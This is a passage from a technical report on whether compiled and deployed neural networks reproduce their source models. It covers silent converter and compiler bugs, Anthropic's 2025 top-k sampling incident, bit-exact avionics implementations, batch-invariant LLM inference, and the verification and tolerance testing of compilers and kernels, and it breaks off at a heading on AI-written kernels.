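*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examines a sample of 200 resolved problem reports about ONNX converters, half for PyTorch and half for TensorFlow. The converter crashed in 112 cases and produced a valid model that behaved wrongly in 65 (33%). Of the 200 problems, 148 occurred in the stage that replaces each framework operator with its ONNX equivalent, which is where a padding mistake would arise.

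Problem reports do not show how often an ordinary conversion goes wrong, so Jajal and colleagues also tested the converters directly. They used 1,761 published models, each available in both frameworks, and 3,544 artificial networks that a program assembled from supported operators. Many of the artificial networks failed to convert or to load. Among the networks that ran, the output differed after conversion for fewer than 1% of the published models, 10% of the artificial PyTorch networks and 84% of the artificial TensorFlow networks.

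Some of these mismatches may be ordinary rounding, because the test counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more, and adjacent FP32 numbers between 1 and 2 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. But rounding does not easily explain why 312 of the 320 artificial networks with mismatches contained a sequence of operators that never occurred in the correctly converted ones. The converters' test suites contained very few of the sequences that the mismatching networks shared. This suggests that a popular architecture benefits from having been converted by many people before, while a network designed for one aircraft system may not. PyTorch has since introduced a new exporter, so the exact rates are out of date.

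More recent work finds silent errors in compilers too. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed faults in the part of PyTorch's compiler that turns Python code into a graph. In one case, the compiler used Python's default rule for when two objects are equal instead of the developer's own. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) and *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looked for new faults with automatically generated networks.

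| Source | Software | Faults | Silent differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jajal and colleagues | ONNX converters | 200 reported by users | 65 (33%) |
| Yuan and colleagues | Front end of PyTorch's compiler | 123 reported by users | 28 (23%) |
| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* | Compilers including TVM, an open-source project | 42 found by testing | 6 (14%) |
| Feng and colleagues | TVM, PyTorch's compiler and ONNX Runtime | 25 found by testing | 10 (40%) |

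User reports probably understate the share of silent errors, because a crash is much easier to notice than a wrong number. The share is higher among the problems that developers consider most serious. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, found that 57 (41%) of the 138 compiler problems that PyTorch's developers had marked as high priority within one year were silent wrong outputs.

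They then examined 116 silent faults in detail. The largest group, with 25 cases, involved code that changes numbers in memory that another variable also uses. A different case shows why one test run may not be enough. A small model should return the next entry in the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time the program calls it. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, so a test of only the first four calls would have found no difference. The compiler had reused code from an earlier call because its check for changes did not cover the model's internal counter.

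Some faults are hard to classify as either rounding or a wrong formula. Softmax scores sum to 1 in exact arithmetic, so PyTorch's compiler replaced such a sum with the constant 1.0. In floating point, the sum can be slightly below 1. If the next operator then rounds down to a whole number, the source model returns 0 and the compiled model returns 1. The compiled model is closer to the exact mathematics, but it no longer behaves like the model that engineers tested. Feng and colleagues reported this to PyTorch's developers, who confirmed it as a bug.

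Such problems also occur in safety-related products. *Scalpel* (2025) tested the lightweight frameworks that run neural networks in cars and found that parameters that did not match after conversion from another framework caused inconsistent outputs or NaN, the floating-point marker for an undefined result.

Rounding alone can cause noticeable errors in software that serves language models. *Ekka* (2026) analysed 70 silent errors in two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of cases, was text that looked normal but scored lower on standard benchmarks. About 19.4% of the errors came from numerical precision, with no mistake in the program's logic.

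### A compiler fault in a production language model

In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the reports to three overlapping faults. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts. At its worst, in one hour on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second, a wrong setting on servers with TPUs (Google's machine-learning chips), occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third was in XLA, the compiler that translates Claude's code for TPUs.

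To write the next token, Claude computes a probability for every candidate and draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, the program considers only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of, say, 0.99, so it must find the highest values in a long list spread over several chips. Anthropic used a fast method called approximate top-k and expected it to make mistakes only among the least probable of the selected tokens.

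The trouble began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, the setting for greedy decoding. They added a workaround and later found the cause. Claude computed the probabilities in BF16, but the TPU's vector processor works in FP32, and XLA by default may run some operations in FP32 to save time. As a result, different steps of the program gave different tokens the highest probability.

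For example, suppose the highest token probability is 0.3005 in FP32, which rounds to about 0.3008 in BF16. If one step finds the maximum in BF16 and the next keeps only tokens whose FP32 probability is at least that maximum, no token qualifies. The rounding difference of 0.0003 excludes even the most probable token, although both steps round correctly.

On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed new sampling code that dealt with the precision mismatch. Engineers believed they had solved the underlying problem, so they removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a separate fault in approximate top-k. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token.

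Anthropic withdrew the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after more user complaints. It also withdrew the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the fault there. It then switched to an exact top-k operation, which had become fast enough to use, and moved some more operations to FP32. Anthropic's public log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident as resolved on 17 September.

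Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks by engineers, and releases it to a small group first. These checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a few wrong tokens barely affect a benchmark score. The fault also came and went depending on which operations ran before and after top-k and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The short program that isolated the fault gave correct results on a CPU.

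Other obstacles slowed the investigation. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the errors occurred.

Anthropic aims to give users answers of the same quality on every type of chip, which is a form of performance-level equivalence. Comparing the approximate top-k with an exact sort of the same probabilities would have been a more sensitive test than a benchmark. But engineers would have had to run it on TPUs, with the compiler settings, batch sizes and neighbouring operations used in production. Tests in another environment could not have found the fault, because the network's weights and formula were correct throughout. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and announced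 that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

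## How bit-exact replication is achieved and what it costs

To return the same bits as the source model, the deployed model has to make the same rounding errors, so more accurate arithmetic does not help. In 2025, Valot and colleagues used a modified ONNX Runtime to run an FP32 network that estimates helicopter weight in both FP32 and FP64. The outputs differed from the source model's by up to 0.0000007 in FP32 and 0.0000006 in FP64. The FP64 version was presumably closer to the exact mathematics, but it did not reproduce the source model's rounding errors.

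### What has to be fixed

One output of LeNet-5's first linear operator is a sum of 400 products and a constant b. A C program could compute it like this:

```
float sum = b;
for (int i = 0; i < 400; i++)
    sum = sum + w[i] * x[i];
```

The loop fixes the order of the additions, with b first instead of last, but the compiler may still use a fused multiply-add or keep `sum` in a register with more precision than FP32. Declaring `sum` as `volatile` makes the program write it to memory, and so round it to FP32, at every step. Both programs must also be set to the same rounding mode.

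The compiled program must also contain exactly the trained weights. Writing a weight as a decimal with too few digits changes it slightly. To avoid this in the 2026 helicopter project, Valot and colleagues consider either writing each weight into the C code in hexadecimal floating-point notation, which represents its bits exactly, or copying the raw bytes into the program. Raw bytes compile much faster, but some target processors store the bytes of a number in the opposite order from the training computer, so engineers may have to reverse them. The flight computer verifies a checksum of the weights when it powers on.

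To match bit for bit on functions such as the exponential, two implementations must evaluate the same polynomial in the same order. ReLU and max pooling only compare numbers, so they never round. Slides from a French doctoral project, *Automatic predictable C code generation of machine learning models for avionics systems* (ETR 2021), list the largest error of generated C code for four networks. The error was zero for the two networks with ReLU, one FP64 and one integer. For the two whose activation functions need an exponential, it was 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ (FP64, tanh) and 6 × 10⁻⁸ (FP32, sigmoid), both about the size of a last-digit difference for numbers near 1. The networks also differed in size and number format, so the activation function may not be the only reason the errors differed.

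### NNEF and its Petri nets

An engineer can reproduce these choices only if someone has written them down. An NNEF description consists of a readable text file for the graph and separate binary files for the weights. Each line of the text computes one named variable, for example `o2 = relu(o1)`, and no line overwrites an earlier result. Every setting is explicit. Padding, for instance, has a separate number for each border, so an engineer can't confuse the Keras and PyTorch conventions.

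NNEF does not formally define when each instruction may run. Gauffriau and colleagues define this with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each variable is a place, and a token there means its value is available. An instruction may run once every place it reads from holds a token. It removes one token from each and puts new tokens in the place for its result, one for each later instruction that needs that result.

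The main example is a network with two branches. The first convolution, o1, feeds both o2 and o4, so it produces two tokens. In one branch o2 feeds o3, in the other o4 feeds o5, and a final part joins o3 and o5. The four convolutions in the branches can run in six orders without using a value before it exists, and a correct program may follow any of them. If the network runs on several processors, each processor has its own token colour, and explicit send and receive instructions pass values between them.

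All six orders give the same bits as long as each operator uses the same kernel, because each operator still receives the same inputs. The Petri net does not specify the order of the additions inside an operator, which is what usually changes the bits. Gauffriau and colleagues had this problem when they programmed the example for an NVIDIA Xavier board. Every execution they recorded followed an allowed order, even after they delayed one branch by a second, but over 100 random inputs the outputs differed from PyTorch's by about 10⁻⁷ on average. They could not remove the difference because they could not find out which convolution algorithm PyTorch had used, and NVIDIA's library lets a programmer select an algorithm without documenting its details.

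### ONNX and its safety profile

NNEF has few users, and Valot and colleagues chose ONNX because far more tools support it. But ONNX is much harder to specify completely. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators, and their definitions change between versions. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX has no formal semantics. They designed a language for stating properties that a verification tool should prove about a network. The language relies on a separate definition of the network's meaning for each ONNX version, so engineers need to record which version they used.

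The SONNX (Safe ONNX) working group, formed in 2024, is writing a stricter definition of part of the ONNX format. Critical Software, itself a member, names Airbus, Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA as other members in its announcement *Dependable AI*. Jenn (2026), in *SONNX*, describes the aim as meeting the needs of safety-critical industries without diverging from standard ONNX. Roy and colleagues note that the group has not announced a release date.

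*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a public software repository that grew out of SONNX, describes each operator in words, as a formula and through examples. It then specifies the operator twice in Why3, a tool for proving programs correct, first as abstract mathematics and then as a step-by-step program that works on C-style arrays. A proof shows that the program implements the abstract specification, and Why3 produces C code from the program. The C code fixes the order of operations, which roughly corresponds to level SL2, but the compiler and the processor can still change the rounding.

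The helicopter engineers did not adopt SONNX. Valot and colleagues object that prescribing the algorithm of every operator rules out optimisations for particular hardware and makes the code much slower. Valot co-authored a SONNX paper and so knows the project first-hand. Critical Software proposes using the verified code to produce trusted outputs and testing faster implementations against them, which partly avoids the problem. However, a faster implementation that adds in a different order will usually match those outputs only within a tolerance, so engineers who need identical bits still have to accept the prescribed order and slower code.

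### C code that engineers can trace

Under aviation software standards, engineers are expected to be able to trace each piece of code to the requirement or model it implements. ACETONE, a code generator developed by researchers at ONERA and partner institutions, is designed to support this tracing. It produces C code by combining a model description with a fixed library of layer functions, according to ANITI's slides *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems* (2023). A separate tool, OTAWA, calculates the longest time the compiled program can take. The researchers tried ACETONE on several networks, including LeNet, the larger image classifier AlexNet and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Its convolutions were not yet very efficient.

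Traceable code can still return different bits from the training framework. In 2025, Valot and colleagues generated C code with ACETONE and onnx2c from a small Keras network that estimates helicopter loads using three linear operators and ReLU. On a flight processor, each version differed from Keras by up to 0.0000007. ReLU does not round, so the differences must come from the sums. The compiler may have used fused instructions, as it did on the same processor in the later helicopter tests.

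Valot and colleagues also had to manually adapt every exported ONNX file before the generators would accept it. Neither generator supported LSTM, an operator that processes a sequence step by step, so the team rebuilt the weight estimator by hand in a design tool.

emmtrix's *New Open-Source Release* (2026) announces another code generator, which turns ONNX files into "portable, deterministic, generic C code". Such code should give the same results each time it runs on a given machine with the same inputs, but its agreement with the source model needs a separate check.

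### The ACAS Xu study

The ACAS Xu networks should be among the easiest to replicate. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes 45 small networks, each with five inputs and five outputs. Each network takes only 13,000 multiplications to run and uses only ReLU activations. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs, so an exact implementation also has to select the same network as the original.

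Gabreau, Teulieres, Jenn and colleagues examined bit-exact replication of this system in *A study of an ACAS-Xu exact implementation using ED-324/ARP6983* (2024). According to Valot and colleagues, it took a lot of work because running the source model involves so many components. To reproduce the model's output bit for bit, engineers have to work out how the framework carries out every operation and then write the same steps for the target. The result is valid for only one version of the framework, and frameworks change regularly. Most of this work comes from the software around the network, so even a small network requires it.

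Engineers can avoid copying the framework by treating the generated C code as the source model. They would generate the code first, run it on a desktop computer and collect all test results from it. They would then only have to make the same C code return the same bits on two machines. However, they would have to repeat every test they ran in the training framework, using code that may be much slower.

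### Two flight processors

The 2026 helicopter project shows that two machines can produce identical results. Its network reads 14 flight parameters at 25 points in time. Valot and colleagues replaced the sigmoid functions in the original design with clamps, which limit a number to the range from 0 to 1, because sigmoids require exponentials, which are slow to compute. They also replaced ReLU, which places no upper limit on the values inside the network. These changes altered the function, so the network might need further training to recover its accuracy. As a side effect, the new network only adds, multiplies and compares, so there are no approximated functions that both machines must compute identically.

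The engineers modelled the network in SCADE, a design tool with a C code generator qualified for aviation software. They compiled the code for two processors and compared the outputs with those of the trained model.

| Processor | Compiler | Number format | Same bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXP T1042 | CompCert, optimised for size or for speed | FP32 | Yes, both |
| NXP T1042 | CompCert, optimised for size or for speed | 16-bit integers | Yes, both |
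| NXP T1042 | Diab | FP32 | No |
| NXP T1042 | Diab, strict floating-point option | FP32 | Yes |
| NXP T1042 | Diab | 16-bit integers | Yes |
| TI TMS570 | TI ARM compiler | FP32, two numbers at a time | Yes |
| TI TMS570 | TI ARM compiler | 16-bit integers | Yes |

Eight of the nine configurations matched. In the ninth, the Diab compiler used fused multiply-add instructions, and disabling them with a single compiler option restored the match. The check covered 2,110 test samples, so it does not prove agreement on every input. But if the C code fixes the order of operations and the compiler respects it, the match should extend to other inputs, and the tests support that reasoning.

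This exactness was practical because the network is small and has a millisecond for each estimate. Valot and colleagues say speed was not a concern in their application. A network that only just met its deadline might miss it without fused instructions.

### Why integers make exactness easier

All four integer configurations matched without a special compiler option. Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits, so the order of addition doesn't affect the sum. A program can split the sum among eight or sixteen running totals, or among several processor cores, and get the same result.

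Engineers have to make sure that the total fits in the integer that stores it. The product of two INT8 numbers is at most 16,384, so the 400 products in LeNet-5's linear operator add up to at most 6,553,600. A 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, enough for 131,071 such products. With 16-bit inputs, a single product can reach about 1.07 billion, so adding two can overflow a 32-bit total. The helicopter engineers therefore calculated the range of values each layer can produce and showed that these ranges fit the chosen number formats.

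Overflow can make the order matter again. Some programs replace a result that is too large with the largest number the format can hold. In INT8, (100 + 100) − 100 then gives 127 − 100 = 27, while 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100.

The steps around the sum also need a fixed rule. After adding the products, an integer network multiplies the total by a scale factor and rounds the result back to a small integer. If one program rounds 2.5 to 2 and another rounds it to 3, their results differ by one quantisation level. Many quantised networks also keep some operators, such as softmax, in floating point, where all the earlier difficulties still apply.

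Integer arithmetic helps two quantised programs agree with each other, but it does not make them agree with an FP32 source model. In the helicopter project, the reference for the integer configurations was presumably also a 16-bit version of the network, because FP32 outputs would hardly ever match. Test results carry over exactly only if they came from the quantised network. Valot and colleagues add that choosing the scale factors and showing that they are correct may take more effort than the speed gain is worth.

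### Language models and batches

A language model in a data centre can give different answers to the same request even when the hardware and software stay the same. The server processes several users' requests together as a batch to use the GPU efficiently, and the fastest kernel for a matrix multiplication depends on the batch size. A large batch has enough outputs to keep all the GPU's processing units busy, so each unit can calculate whole sums. A small batch would leave some units idle, so the kernel may split each sum between several units and add their partial totals at the end.

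For example, take the four numbers 2²⁴, 1, −2²⁴ and 1, whose exact sum is 2. Adding them in order in FP32 gives 1, because rounding drops the first 1. If one unit adds the first and third numbers and another adds the second and fourth, the partial totals are 0 and 2, and the result is 2.

Even if identical batches always give identical bits, users do not control how many other requests are batched with theirs, so the output appears to them to vary at random.

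In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

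Their remedy is a set of *batch-invariant* kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. Matrix multiplication, normalisation and attention all needed new kernels. Attention combines information from all earlier tokens, and a fast kernel divides those tokens among the processing units. If the number of parts depends on how busy the GPU is, so does the order of the additions. The new attention kernel fixes the size of each part. With parts of 256 tokens, for example, it always divides 1,000 earlier tokens into three parts of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

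The new kernels were slower. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen3 model with eight billion weights took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with the standard version of the serving program vLLM. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, about 1.6 times the original time. Later the same month, SGLang's developers reported an average slowdown of about 34% for their own version. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different workloads. vLLM has since added a batch-invariant mode.

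Batch invariance makes an individual test result reusable in a safety argument, because a prompt tested at temperature zero on an otherwise idle server will get the same answer on a busy server with the same hardware, software and settings. Without it, the test shows only one of the answers that users may receive.

### Agreement between different GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels make results repeatable on one type of machine, but they don't guarantee the same results on another type, because the circuits for matrix multiplication can differ, as they do between the A100 and the L40S. Rearranging the blocks can't change how a circuit adds numbers internally. The number of GPUs can also matter, because a server that splits each sum over four GPUs has four partial totals to combine instead of two.

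One solution is to use only operations that every GPU rounds in the same way. *Verde* (Arun et al., 2025) presents RepOps, a library that fixes the order of floating-point operations so that different GPUs return the same bits. This limits the use of each chip's fastest circuits. Badash and colleagues instead worked out how NVIDIA's matrix circuits order and round their additions, then reproduced the results on an ordinary CPU. The GPU can then run at full speed, but the CPU takes far longer to do the same calculation, and a new generation of chips may require a new analysis.

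Developers need either method only if their evidence comes from different hardware. They can avoid both by testing on the same type and number of GPUs that will serve users, although they may have to repeat the tests whenever the data centre operator replaces its machines.

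## Proving or testing that a compiler preserves the network

The helicopter engineers got identical results from two processors because their C code fixed the order of operations and the compilers, with the right options, preserved that order. Most compilers don't guarantee this. Engineers can prove a compiler correct once for every program it will ever compile, or they can prove after each run that the output program matches the input program, which is called *translation validation*. They can also run both programs on sample inputs and compare the results.

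| Approach | What it shows | Usual arithmetic | What engineers have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified compiler | Every program the compiler accepts keeps its behaviour | That of the source language, which may include rounding | The formal definitions of the source language and the processor, the proof checker, and any tools that run after the compiler |
| Translation validation | One compiled program matches its source | Exact bits for integer code, real numbers for most network code | The solver and its model of each operation |
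| Testing | The two programs agree on the inputs tried | The chip's own | The reference program, the choice of inputs and the tolerance |

### Proving the compiler once

The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, one of the C compilers used in the helicopter project. Its developers wrote most of it in Rocq (formerly Coq), a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. CompCert translates C into assembly code through a series of intermediate languages, each with a formal definition of what its programs do. For every step from C to assembly, the developers proved that the translated program does only what the program before it could have done. If the C code adds 400 floating-point products in a certain order, the assembly code must therefore give the same result as adding them in that order.

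CompCert's proof starts from the C code, so it does not show that the C code implements the network correctly. It also covers only ordinary processors such as PowerPC and ARM. Gaonkar, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* that CompCert does not support the large built-in operations of machine-learning chips.

They also describe two verified compilers that start closer to the network. Liu and colleagues' compiler takes formulas over whole arrays, and Courant and Leroy's takes a restricted class of loops. Both produce C or C-like code and are verified in Rocq. With Liu and colleagues' compiler, the programmer writes what to compute, then chooses a *schedule*, which determines how the loops run. Each scheduling step is a rewrite with its own proof.

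Some of these steps preserve every bit. Adding two lists of 1,000 numbers element by element gives the same results in one loop as in ten blocks of 100, because each addition has the same inputs. But splitting a single sum of 1,000 numbers into ten partial sums can change the rounding, so what the proof guarantees depends on whether it assumes exact or rounded arithmetic.

### Checking each run with a solver

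Proving a compiler correct takes a lot of expert work, and a new optimisation needs a new proof. Translation validation instead checks each compilation, so the compiler itself doesn't need a proof. A tool turns the source and compiled programs into formulas and uses a solver to search for an input that gives different outputs. Suppose a compiler replaced (x / 2) × 2 with x in integer arithmetic. The solver could return x = 3, for which the original gives 2 and the compiled program gives 3. If the solver proves that no such input exists, that compilation was correct, even if the compiler makes mistakes on other programs.

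CompCert combines both approaches when choosing which values to keep in the processor's registers. Unproved code proposes an assignment, and a checker with its own correctness proof accepts or rejects it.

Alive2 is a widely used validator for LLVM, a framework on which many compilers are built. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, report that its solver can run out of time on long or complicated code, that a proof for 32-bit integers does not cover 64-bit ones, and that Alive2 checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions. If it checked only the first ten steps of a 400-term sum in LeNet-5, it could miss an error in step 11.

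The tool Trivet uses a language model to write a proof or find a counterexample, and the proof checker Lean then verifies the answer. A mistake by the language model wastes time but cannot produce a false verdict. Trivet settled 147 of 148 test cases, including 27 with loops, although it supports only a restricted class of loops. Earlier, in 2022, Bang, Nam and colleagues brought solver-based translation validation to machine-learning compilers with a tool called mlir-tv.

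### A rewrite that is exact only over the real numbers

Suppose a network multiplies three matrices, and the compiler replaces (A·B)·C with A·(B·C). If A and B are 1,000 by 1,000 and C is a single column, the original order needs 1,001,000,000 multiplications and the new order needs 2,000,000.

Over the real numbers, the two are equal. For one row of A, with entries aⱼ, the output is

Σₖ (Σⱼ aⱼ bⱼₖ) cₖ = Σⱼ aⱼ (Σₖ bⱼₖ cₖ),

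because both sides add up the products aⱼ bⱼₖ cₖ for every pair of j and k. Now take these matrices in FP32:

```
A = ( 1  1 )     B = ( 2^24  -2^24 )     C = ( 1 )
                     (    1      0 )         ( 1 )
```

The original version computes A·B = (2²⁴ + 1, −2²⁴) first. FP32 rounds the first entry to 2²⁴, so multiplying by C gives 0. The compiler's version computes B·C first, which is a column with entries 0 and 1, and multiplying by A gives 1. The compiler's version is the accurate one here, but it might not be with other matrices.

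Multiplying every entry of B by 1,024 changes the two results to 0 and 1,024. A proof that the formulas are equal over the real numbers therefore does not bound the difference between the programs by any tolerance e.

A validator that used floating-point arithmetic would find a counterexample like this one and reject the rewrite, along with most other optimisations that regroup sums. Floating-point proofs are also slow. *Axon* (2026) presents a tool that searches for faster versions of array programs. The tool's solver took 0.15 seconds to check one exchange of two multiplications over the real numbers and 247.75 seconds in floating point.

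Most tools for network code therefore prove equality over the real numbers, which is agreement at level SL0. This rules out a wrong formula but not rounding errors. For example, a BF16 running total that stops at 256 when adding 400 ones would still pass.

### Rewrite rules and whole graphs

Google's compiler XLA has a component with 175 rules for replacing part of a graph with a faster equivalent. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proved 115 of these rules correct for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions.

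A rewrite rule that is correct for lists can be wrong for grids. In an example from Arora and colleagues, the original program keeps the first half of an array along each dimension, and the rewritten one keeps every second element. Both then zero every element whose index, counting from 0, is at least 1 in every dimension. Given the list (a, b, c, d), the original keeps (a, b) and the rewritten one keeps (a, c), but both end with (a, 0). In a grid, both programs leave the whole first row and first column unchanged, so the results differ. TensorRight calculates how many dimensions it has to check to prove a rule for any number of dimensions. It proved 108 of the rules in under a second each.

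Some of XLA's rewrite rules were more cautious than necessary. Its developers had excluded one case of merging padding into a convolution, with the comment "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved that a version of the rule that includes this case is correct.

TensorRight could not express 54 of the 175 rules, including all 29 that depend on how an array is laid out in memory. The proofs apply to the rules as Arora and colleagues restated them, so XLA's own code could still contain mistakes. The proofs also do not cover number formats or the machine code for individual operators, where the XLA problems behind Anthropic's 2025 incident arose.

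Other tools check programs that an optimiser has found by searching through many candidates. Mirage compares each candidate with the original on random inputs, using modular arithmetic to avoid rounding. A match makes equality very likely but does not prove it. Such tests need fixed array sizes, so *Prism* (2026) instead uses an e-graph, a data structure that groups expressions known to be equal. It applies algebraic rules until both programs are in the same group. Axon proves equality for arrays of any size with a known number of dimensions, then tests the rounding on random floating-point inputs. *How well does graph superoptimization transfer?* (2026) describes an optimiser for Ascend chips that offers both rule-based proofs and random tests. The optimiser cannot prove that a correct candidate equals the original if its rules lack a necessary identity.

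E-graphs can also compare entire models. In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compare a model's graph for a single device with the graph that spreads it over many. Their tool, Scalify, checked Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, within minutes by working layer by layer and reusing results for identical layers. It detected 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software. One fault in that software put the numbers in an attention operator's output in the wrong places, although the array still had the expected shape. The proof excludes numerical error, and Zulkifli and colleagues note that a verified model may still perform badly because of it.

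Zhan and colleagues compare models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with their faster versions in vLLM. Their tool detected 10 of 13 known bugs and found eight new ones. For example, vLLM ignored a setting that controls how some GPT-2 models scale their attention scores. The tool uses a solver to prove its rules for rearranging arrays, but it only tests its rules for linear operators, softmax and merged attention kernels on random inputs. Those operators do most of the arithmetic, so a verdict of "equivalent" depends on these tests as well as on proof.

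### From the compiler to the accelerator

Some accelerator chips can run a whole layer with one command. To use such a command, the compiler has to configure the chip and arrange the data as the hardware expects, and most verified compilers don't cover this step. In September 2026, Gaonkar and colleagues presented Bolt, the first framework to verify this step against a formal model of the hardware.

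Their hardest case was a linear operator on FlexASR, an accelerator for speech recognition. The source program has five loops, while the accelerator's version has 28, nested up to seven deep. The user first rewrites the source so that its loops correspond to the accelerator's, then specifies which hardware buffer holds which array element. A solver checks that the two versions continue to agree as the loops run.

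Six mappings were verified on two accelerators, four of them at the sizes the real hardware uses. The slowest of these four took 5.7 hours to verify. The linear operator and one convolution exceeded the six-hour limit at larger sizes, so their proofs cover only scaled-down versions. Engineers also have to trust the hardware model and the rules for rewriting the source.

The FlexASR accelerator has its own number formats. Bolt treats addition and multiplication in these formats as unknown functions, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs, so the solver's proof holds for any rounding rule. However, the user must first replace the source program's real-number operations with the accelerator's, and the proof does not measure how much that replacement changes the result.

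### Proofs about individual kernels

Engineers rewrite the same few dozen operators for each new chip and number format, with many chances to make mistakes. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) runs a new kernel and a trusted one on symbols instead of numbers, so each output is a formula. Algebra software then checks whether the formulas are equal. An old vLLM kernel for encoding word positions computed c₀x₀ − s₀x₂ instead of the correct c₀x₀ − s₀x₁. The difference is s₀(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 when s₀ = x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.

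A study of 2,408 kernels found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. A tolerance-based test would have caught only an estimated 47 of the 82, even if it could try every possible input. Some of the kernels whose bugs it would have missed wrote outside their output array or used leftover values in memory.

Tests missed six of the bugs because the errors fell within the tolerance. In one library, a kernel stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε a small constant, and later recovers v from r. The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel computes 1/r² + ε. The result is wrong by 2ε, which can be smaller than the rounding differences a test has to allow. Exact algebra has no rounding, so a check that uses it can detect the error.

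Each RACER check applies to one set of array sizes and thread counts. It also stops at PTX, an intermediate language that NVIDIA's software still has to translate into machine code.

*RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) combines proof with testing. AI agents rewrite the new kernel and the reference as simpler programs, each of which must return the same bits as its original in every test. The agents then prove that the simpler programs compute the same real-number formula, but only the tests link these programs to the original kernels.

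Fourteen AI-written kernels went through the whole process, at a median of 143 minutes each, and 11 passed. Two of the others used instructions that the proof language did not support. The third computed a sigmoid with a polynomial in place of the exponential. The polynomial and the exponential are different functions over the real numbers, so the proof failed, although the kernel may be accurate enough. Requiring equality over the real numbers can therefore rule out an acceptable approximation. It also ignores rounding error, so a kernel that passes may still be too inaccurate.

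### Random networks and the tolerance check

Tests use the chip's own arithmetic, so they can reveal rounding problems that these proofs leave out. To find compiler faults, developers use *fuzzing*. A program builds a random network one operator at a time, choosing operators that accept the shapes produced so far, and fills it with random numbers. It then compiles the network with two compilers, or with one compiler with optimisation on and off, and compares the outputs. The right answer is unknown, but a large disagreement means that at least one version is probably wrong. Fuzzing found many of the compiler faults counted earlier, but it cannot reveal a mistake that both versions share.

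Correct versions also disagree slightly, so the test needs a tolerance. The usual check is

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|,

where a is an output of the new program, b is the reference output, and atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances. Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, gives PyTorch's defaults for BF16 as atol = 0.00001 and rtol = 0.016. A reference output of 2 may then differ by up to 0.03201.

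A large atol makes the check meaningless for small outputs. Suppose every correct output is about 0.004, and atol and rtol are both 0.01. A kernel that only returns zeros would pass, because its error is about 0.004 and the check allows 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.004 = 0.01004.

Tight tolerances, by contrast, can reject correct kernels. Shi found that PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of runs of correct kernels from one library, often because the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case the kernel returned 0.00146484 and a double-precision calculation gave 0.00146491, but the BF16 reference returned 0.0018158.

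Often no single tolerance works. *MKEvolve* (2026) shows that, for an attention block in BF16, an absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, while 0.01 missed two of five planted bugs. The acceptable error also depends on the input. Correct versions of one normalisation kernel that Shi studied needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random data and 0.125 on rows whose values were close to zero and nearly equal in magnitude.

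Developers tend to respond to false alarms by loosening the test. From the histories of 11 kernel libraries, Shi estimates that developers loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. One vLLM test, with both tolerances set to 0.5, missed a fault that caused reads from the wrong place in memory.

### Kernels written by AI

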